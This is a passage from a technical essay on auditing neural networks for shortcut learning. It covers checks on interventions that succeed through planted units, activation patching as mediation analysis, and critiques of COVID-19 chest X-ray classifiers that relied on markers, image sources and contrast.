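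In the simplest version, they added a unit with the output

a = max(0, u · x − b),

where x is the internal state at some layer, u is a direction, and b lies slightly above the highest value of u · x on any test sentence. The unit is silent on every test sentence, so the model's decisions stay the same. An intervention that pushes the state past b wakes the unit, which can then push the output towards one of the answers.

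In one task, the model continued a sentence such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". An intervention succeeded if it made the model choose the other word. Liu and Chen then switched off the planted units and repeated the intervention. If the model went back to its original choice, the intervention had succeeded for the wrong reason, because it relied on the planted units.

On the pronoun task, rejecting interventions that move the state far from natural ones was worse than guessing as a way to screen out wrong-pathway successes. The distance to the nearest natural state identified these successes with an AUC of 0.21 to 0.46, so they were usually closer to natural states than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small shift in the state can activate a planted unit, while changing the answer through the model's own computation often takes a larger one.

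A check further downstream did better. It limits each later neuron to its range in natural runs with the same answer and measures how much of the preference for that answer disappears. Its AUC was 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway drove single neurons outside their usual ranges. This high AUC partly follows from the test's design, because limiting a unit to zero when it is silent in natural runs nearly repeats the step that defines a wrong-pathway success. In a harder test, where every neuron in the pathway stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the AUC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. A refined check reached 0.73 to 0.85 in most of these cases but was at chance for pronouns in Qwen2.5-7B (0.48).

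Optimised interventions are especially likely to mislead. Distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to find the direction along which swapping activations most reliably changes the answer. Because it can select any direction that works, a high success rate is little evidence about the model's own mechanism. On the pronoun task, when the planted pathways visibly affected single neurons, 81% to 100% of the method's successes depended mainly on those pathways. In GPT-2, a penalty for unnatural downstream activity cut this share from nearly all to under 5%.

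In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended strongly on neurons outside their usual ranges. This suggests that wrong pathways of this kind are rare, since the same check caught 80% to 94% of the successes that used them when Liu and Chen planted them. The check caught at most 2.6% of wrong-pathway successes that worked through unusual combinations, so these could be common but undetected. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, when the search had to avoid the most obvious directions, about 30% of its successes on a verb-agreement task depended on out-of-range activity. Liu and Chen call these only candidates for wrong-pathway successes, because later layers may compensate when the check limits earlier ones.

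### Mediation analysis and edited inputs

Patching is a form of mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator. A medical researcher might use it to estimate how much of a drug's benefit comes from lower blood pressure. In patching, the feature is the treatment and the component's state is the mediator.

| | Medical study | Activation patching |
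|---|---|---|
| Hidden causes of both mediator and outcome | Researchers have to assume that they have accounted for them | No threat, because the auditor sets the state |
| Outcome with the treatment but the mediator's untreated value | Nobody can observe it in a patient, so estimating it takes a further assumption | The auditor can run it, though the model may never reach this combination by itself |
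| What the mediator represents | Usually a measured quantity | A state that may carry several features |
| Interaction with other pathways | May be present | Hard to avoid, because the residual stream bypasses every component |

Patching needs no ignorability assumption about the component, but it still requires researchers to interpret the patched state and account for the rest of the network.

Editing the input measures the total effect, Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0), which is the model's reliance on the feature if the edit changes nothing else. Copying part of a layer's state from the other input's run shows which components carry that effect. If the layer's complete state were copied at every word, the model would reproduce the other input's output exactly, which adds nothing to the result of the input edit. In the physics questions, the edited versions had already shown that Qwen's confidence depends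 on irrelevant numbers before researchers switched off any attention heads.

An auditor with access to a model's activations still has to separate the shortcut feature, such as reply length, from other features that vary with it. If lengthening a reply always adds information, the activations for the longer reply will also reflect that information. The auditor can instead edit the activations along one direction, as in concept erasure, but then has to show that this direction represents only length.

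Patching can detect effects that cancel each other out. GPT-2 has two heads that push towards the wrong name while others push towards the right one. If one component of a reward model raised the score of polite replies and another lowered it equally, editing a reply's politeness would not change its score, but patching either component would. This matters if the two effects might not cancel on other inputs.

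Knowing where an effect arises also suggests a repair, such as switching off head 11. The auditor then has to test the repaired model with edited inputs again, because a repair can reverse the model's response to a shortcut instead of removing it, as switching off head 11 did on average.

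## Four kinds of test applied to COVID-19 chest X-ray models

Early in the pandemic, researchers published many neural networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 accurately in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way and looked for shortcuts with four kinds of test: X-rays from outside hospitals, heat maps, generated counterfactual images and manual edits to images. The original models probably put few patients at risk. DeGrave told the Allen School (2021), the team's computer science school, that clinical use was "rare or nonexistent", since doctors mostly diagnose COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

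### Where the images came from

DeGrave and colleagues followed common practice for their first dataset, taking 408 positive images from a collection of publication figures and other online sources, and 112,120 negative images from a single American hospital. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore predicts the diagnosis perfectly, and overlap fails because neither source has both positive and negative images. The records alone would give only wide bounds on how much a model relies on the source.

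*Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), a study of pneumonia models, included a trivial model that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients by how common pneumonia was in their hospital system. A similar model would get every diagnosis right on the COVID-19 dataset. One usual remedy is to train a network whose features can't be used to identify the source of an X-ray, but on this dataset those features couldn't be used to identify the diagnosis either.

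Overlap still fails in the second dataset for the collection an image belongs to, because the 1,596 positive images come from one collection and the 96,270 negative images from another. The two collections look better matched than the sources in the first dataset, since both come from the Valencia region of Spain and one research team published both. However, the negatives come from one hospital and the positives from several, and the collections cover different periods.

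### Performance at other hospitals

The networks trained on the first dataset did well on new images from the same sources but lost about half of their predictive performance on the Spanish images. Those trained on the Spanish images also did much worse on the first dataset. DeGrave and colleagues take this as evidence of shortcuts, since genuine signs of disease should look similar everywhere.

This inference requires that nothing else relevant changed between the hospitals. Suppose a model reports only whether it sees lung opacity, which is present in 90% of patients with COVID-19 and 10% of the others. For a score with two values, the AUC is

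½ + ½ × (true positive rate − false positive rate),

which is 0.90 here. If a new hospital has milder cases and only 50% of its COVID-19 patients show opacity, the AUC falls to 0.70. The model has lost half of its advantage over guessing without using any shortcut.

Something like this could have happened here, because images in publications probably show clearer signs of disease than those from Spanish hospitals, where a laboratory test determined the label. DeGrave and colleagues therefore relabelled the Spanish images, counting as positive only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The gap persisted after relabelling and also with simpler models, including a logistic regression on 1,024 fixed features, so the original network's flexibility did not cause it.

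These checks make shortcuts the most likely explanation, but they can't cover every difference. For example, among patients with visible signs, those in publications may still be the more striking cases.

Later studies show how much such differences can matter. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models*, Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024) retrained ten published models on images from 25 British hospitals. The AUCs were 0.65 to 0.78 at another British hospital and 0.59 to 0.71 at a Spanish one. But the British images were labelled positive if the patient had a positive test from 14 days before the X-ray to 28 days after it, while the Spanish label required one within 24 hours. Radiologists could see no signs of the disease in 76 of the 426 Spanish positives, and the best model missed 99% of these.

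The mix of patients can have as large an effect. That model's AUC was 0.71 in Spain and 0.78 at the outside British hospital, but it was 0.88 in a subset of the British patients that excluded those with other kinds of pneumonia.

Performance can even improve at a new hospital. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a network to recognise 14 findings in images from the American hospital that supplied the COVID-19 negatives. Averaged over the findings that each new site shared with the training hospital, its AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford but rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Vietnam. They attribute the rise to cleaner labels, because five radiologists agreed on the Vietnamese ones, whereas the training hospital's came from automated searches of written reports. A gain this large could hide the drop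 in performance caused by losing a shortcut.

The result of a test also depends on the measure used. At Stanford, the network's sensitivity for edema (fluid in the lungs) fell from 0.424 to 0.008 at the original threshold, although its AUC stayed above 0.82. An auditor who looked only at sensitivity would have thought the network could no longer recognise edema.

### What the heat maps highlighted

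A fall in performance does not show which shortcut a model uses. DeGrave and colleagues looked for candidates by making heat maps with Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines. Their baselines were COVID-negative images from the training data.

The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs. They also frequently highlighted laterality markers, the letters that label the left or right side of the body, whose style differed between the sources. Other highlighted features included arrows found only in the online images. The maps also highlighted the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Radiologists do not routinely use these three areas to assess COVID-19, but their appearance varies with the patient's position and with the projection (whether the beam passes through the chest from back to front or front to back).

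DeGrave and colleagues say their method is guaranteed to assign importance to important pixels and none to unimportant ones. The first guarantee is too strong, because a pixel's contributions can cancel out when the method averages over baselines. A heat map also shows where the relevant pixels are, but not which of their properties matters. A highlighted diaphragm, for example, could reflect the patient's position, the projection or disease at the base of the lungs.

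Heat maps also help little in spotting individual mistakes. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest and added this measure to an error detector based on the model's confidence. The detector's AUC never improved by more than 0.011.

### Generated counterfactual images

DeGrave and colleagues next trained a pair of generative networks, one to make negative images look positive and one to do the reverse. They penalized the networks when converting an image and then converting it back did not restore the original, which discouraged unnecessary changes. To make an image look positive, the generator made the lungs more opaque, as a radiologist would expect. The generators also often added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the image borders.

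The classifiers reliably assigned the converted images to their new class. DeGrave explains in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that the generators must therefore have changed features that the classifiers used. This is right, but it does not show which changes mattered. A classifier that used only lung opacity would have switched its prediction, and so would one that used only the markers. The result also does not support the preprint's stronger conclusion that the generators altered most of the features the classifiers used, because the altered features only had to outweigh the rest.

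The generators learned from the images, not the classifiers, so their visible changes are evidence of what a classifier could use. The generators may also have made changes that are too faint for people to notice but that a classifier might respond to.

*RoentMod* comes closer to a clean edit. It adds a chosen disease to a normal X-ray, and human readers screen the results. The researchers discarded images that looked unrealistic or showed an unintended disease outside the eight under study, then measured how the remaining edits changed a model's predictions for each condition. This screening can't catch side effects that readers don't see.

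### Swapped markers and moved shoulders

Editing one suspected feature by hand avoids changing several features at once. In their main example, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the laterality markers of a positive and a negative image. The model's log-odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image, which cut the odds by a factor of about 280, and rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which raised the odds by a factor of about a million.

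Pasting any rectangle into an X-ray may change a network's score, so the researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Judging by their p-values, none of these patches lowered the positive image's score by more than the marker did, and four raised the negative image's score by more. Because the random patches also came from the other image, they partly control for differences in brightness and grain between the sources. They control less well for the sharp edges of the letters, which most random patches lack. Swapping markers between two images from the same source would help show whether the network responds to the style of the marker or to any new marker.

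The other edit concerned the shoulders, which tended to reach the upper border in positive images and sit slightly lower in negative ones. Moving the shoulder region of a negative image to the top corners raised the log-odds by 6.57, multiplying the odds by about 700. Only four of 1,000 random patches moved to the same corners had a larger effect. This edit is less natural than the marker swap because it cuts out part of the body and pastes it elsewhere.

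These edits are the most direct evidence that the finished models relied on particular shortcuts. However, the p-values compare patches within the same images, so they do not show the average size of the effect across patients. A change in log-odds also does not show whether the diagnosis changed, because that depends on the starting score. For example, if the odds start at one in a billion, a millionfold increase raises them to only one in a thousand, which could leave the diagnosis unchanged.

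### Why good results elsewhere would not have cleared the models

Some shortcuts work at more than one hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the projection of an X-ray in new images from both the training sources and external sources. The difference in shoulder position between positive and negative images also occurred in both datasets. A COVID-19 model that used such features could keep some of its performance at a new hospital without recognising the disease.

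Harkness and colleagues report that 83% of the positive images in the British training data had the front-to-back projection, which hospitals use for patients who are too ill to get into the standard position, compared with 65% of the negative ones. By the formula above, a model that used only the projection would have an AUC of 0.59, and the same AUC at any other hospital where the projection was used at the same rates for positive and negative images.

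The projection is a shortcut only where it is uninformative, as in the Spanish images that Harkness and colleagues used, which all have the same projection. Good external results therefore support using a model at hospitals like those in the test, but they do not show that the model relies on signs of disease.

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that signs of COVID-19 account for only a minority of their models' performance. They attribute the lost half to shortcuts that fail on data from other sources, and part of the remaining half to shortcuts that still work there. The size of that part is uncertain. The shoulder edit suggests that the models used position, but a network's ability to recognise sex does not show that a COVID-19 model used sex in its predictions.

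Researchers still publish external tests without the other three kinds. *Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs* reports results from an independent hospital for a model that distinguishes COVID-19 from viral pneumonia. Its stated limitations are that the model was not tested for reliance on markers, borders or areas outside the lungs, and that some confounding may remain.

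### Exchanging the sources of sick and healthy patients

A more informative external test reverses the association between source and diagnosis. In *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning*, Dhont, Wolfs and Verhaegen (2022) used two datasets. One contained images of both sick and healthy patients from Valencia, and the other was COVIDx, a popular public dataset whose positives come from five online collections and whose negatives come from a sixth. They trained four networks on the positives of one dataset and the negatives of the other, then tested them on the opposite combination.

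The next table gives the share of test images that the networks classified as positive. The figures for healthy patients follow from the published precision and recall, given 300 test images in each class.

| Training images | Test images | Sick patients called positive | Healthy patients called positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valencia positives, COVIDx negatives | COVIDx positives, Valencia negatives | 42–80% | 95–100% |
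| COVIDx positives, Valencia negatives | Valencia positives, COVIDx negatives | 4–8% | 17–45% |

When all the Valencia images in training were positive, the networks classified nearly every healthy patient from Valencia as sick. When all were negative, the networks missed at least 92% of the sick patients from Valencia. The results were more mixed for the other test images, which came from collections not used in training.

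Harder images or noisier labels would bring a model's accuracy closer to chance, but they would not normally make the model wrong nearly every time. These results are much stronger evidence that the networks had learned the source than an ordinary fall in performance would be. The test requires at least one source with both sick and healthy patients, so DeGrave and colleagues could not have run it on their first dataset alone.

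Dhont and colleagues also blacked out everything outside the lungs, in both training and test images. Networks trained on COVIDx performed about as well as before on COVIDx test images and still did much worse on images from Valencia. They conclude that the bias comes from overall pixel values, such as contrast, and not from text. The experiment shows that networks can perform about as well without the markers, but it does not show that networks trained on full images ignore them. The marker swaps suggest that at least some of those networks use the markers. Blacking out the background also leaves the outline of the lungs, which may reflect the patient's position.

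Masking tests can miss a shortcut too. *Mask of truth* (2024) compared AUCs on differently masked images and found strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays, but no evidence of them for glaucoma, where they may be harder to detect. The paper describes its method as a way to assess the risk of shortcut learning, not its presence.

### Shortcut detectives

Differences in contrast are hard to edit out of X-rays because disease also changes contrast. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) instead check a dataset for these differences before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. They randomly divided 46,894 normal chest X-rays into two halves and changed the sharpness or contrast of one half. They then trained a network, which they call a shortcut detective, to tell the halves apart. The network has to use that change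 because nothing else differs systematically between the halves.

A network used to detect shortcuts must pass two tests. First, it should be unable to separate positive from negative images from Henry Ford Health, where the same hospitals supplied both classes over the same months. Five network designs had AUCs of 0.47 to 0.56 on these images. Second, it should separate the classes perfectly after researchers change the sharpness or contrast of one class, and all five designs did.

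The table shows how well one detective design separated positive from negative images in each dataset. The last two columns give the AUCs of two diagnostic models.

| Images | Sharpness detective | Contrast detective | Model trained on COVIDx | Model trained on Henry Ford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 0.84 | 0.81 | 1.00 | not reported |
| Henry Ford | 0.56 | 0.48 | not reported | 0.78 |
| University of Wisconsin | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
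| Valencia | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| MIDRC (several institutions) | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.75 |

The detectives' results show that a model trained on COVIDx could use sharpness and contrast, but not that it does, because the detectives are not tests of the diagnostic model itself. The sharpness detective would score 0.84 on COVIDx whether the diagnostic model relied on sharpness, markers or the lungs. The diagnostic model's fall from 1.00 to about 0.60 makes some shortcut likely, but that shortcut could be another difference between COVIDx's sources. To test whether the model uses sharpness and contrast, an auditor could apply the same changes in both to its inputs and record how its scores respond. The auditor would also have to check that blurring an image does not hide faint signs of disease.

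A clean result also covers only the properties tested. Zhang and colleagues describe the last three datasets in the table as free of these shortcuts, although by their own rule any AUC significantly different from 0.5 indicates one. For example, the contrast detective's AUC interval for Valencia was 0.55 to 0.57. With thousands of images, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant, so the size of the AUC is more informative, but Zhang and colleagues set no threshold for it.

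The Henry Ford model performed consistently at all the outside sites. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) reports a similar pattern, with an AUC of 0.82 on a later internal test set and 0.79 to 0.82 elsewhere. Collecting both classes at the same hospitals, as DeGrave and Janizek also recommend, seems to produce models that score lower on internal tests but lose less accuracy at outside sites.

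### A component that attends to the text

*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026) looked for marker shortcuts inside a network by running 200 images from the online COVID-19 collection through a vision transformer trained on ordinary photographs. In 62% of the images, one attention head concentrated on the top left corner, where hospitals often stamp text. Filling in the corner with tissue-like texture raised the head's attention to the lungs by 52% on average in those images and left it almost unchanged in the others.

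They then switched off the head in a version of the network trained to diagnose chest X-rays. This changed 4.9% of the diagnoses where the head had focused on the corner and 5.2% of those where it had not. Switching off two more heads raised these figures to 9.8% and 11.7%.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the shortcut survives the removal of these three heads because other components also carry the text information. The results fit equally well with a classifier that does not use the text at all. The head already attended to the corner before the network had seen any diagnoses, perhaps because text has high contrast, and the diagnostic version was not trained to detect COVID-19. Filling in the text on the image and recording whether the diagnosis changes would help separate the two explanations, because this removes the text for every component at once.
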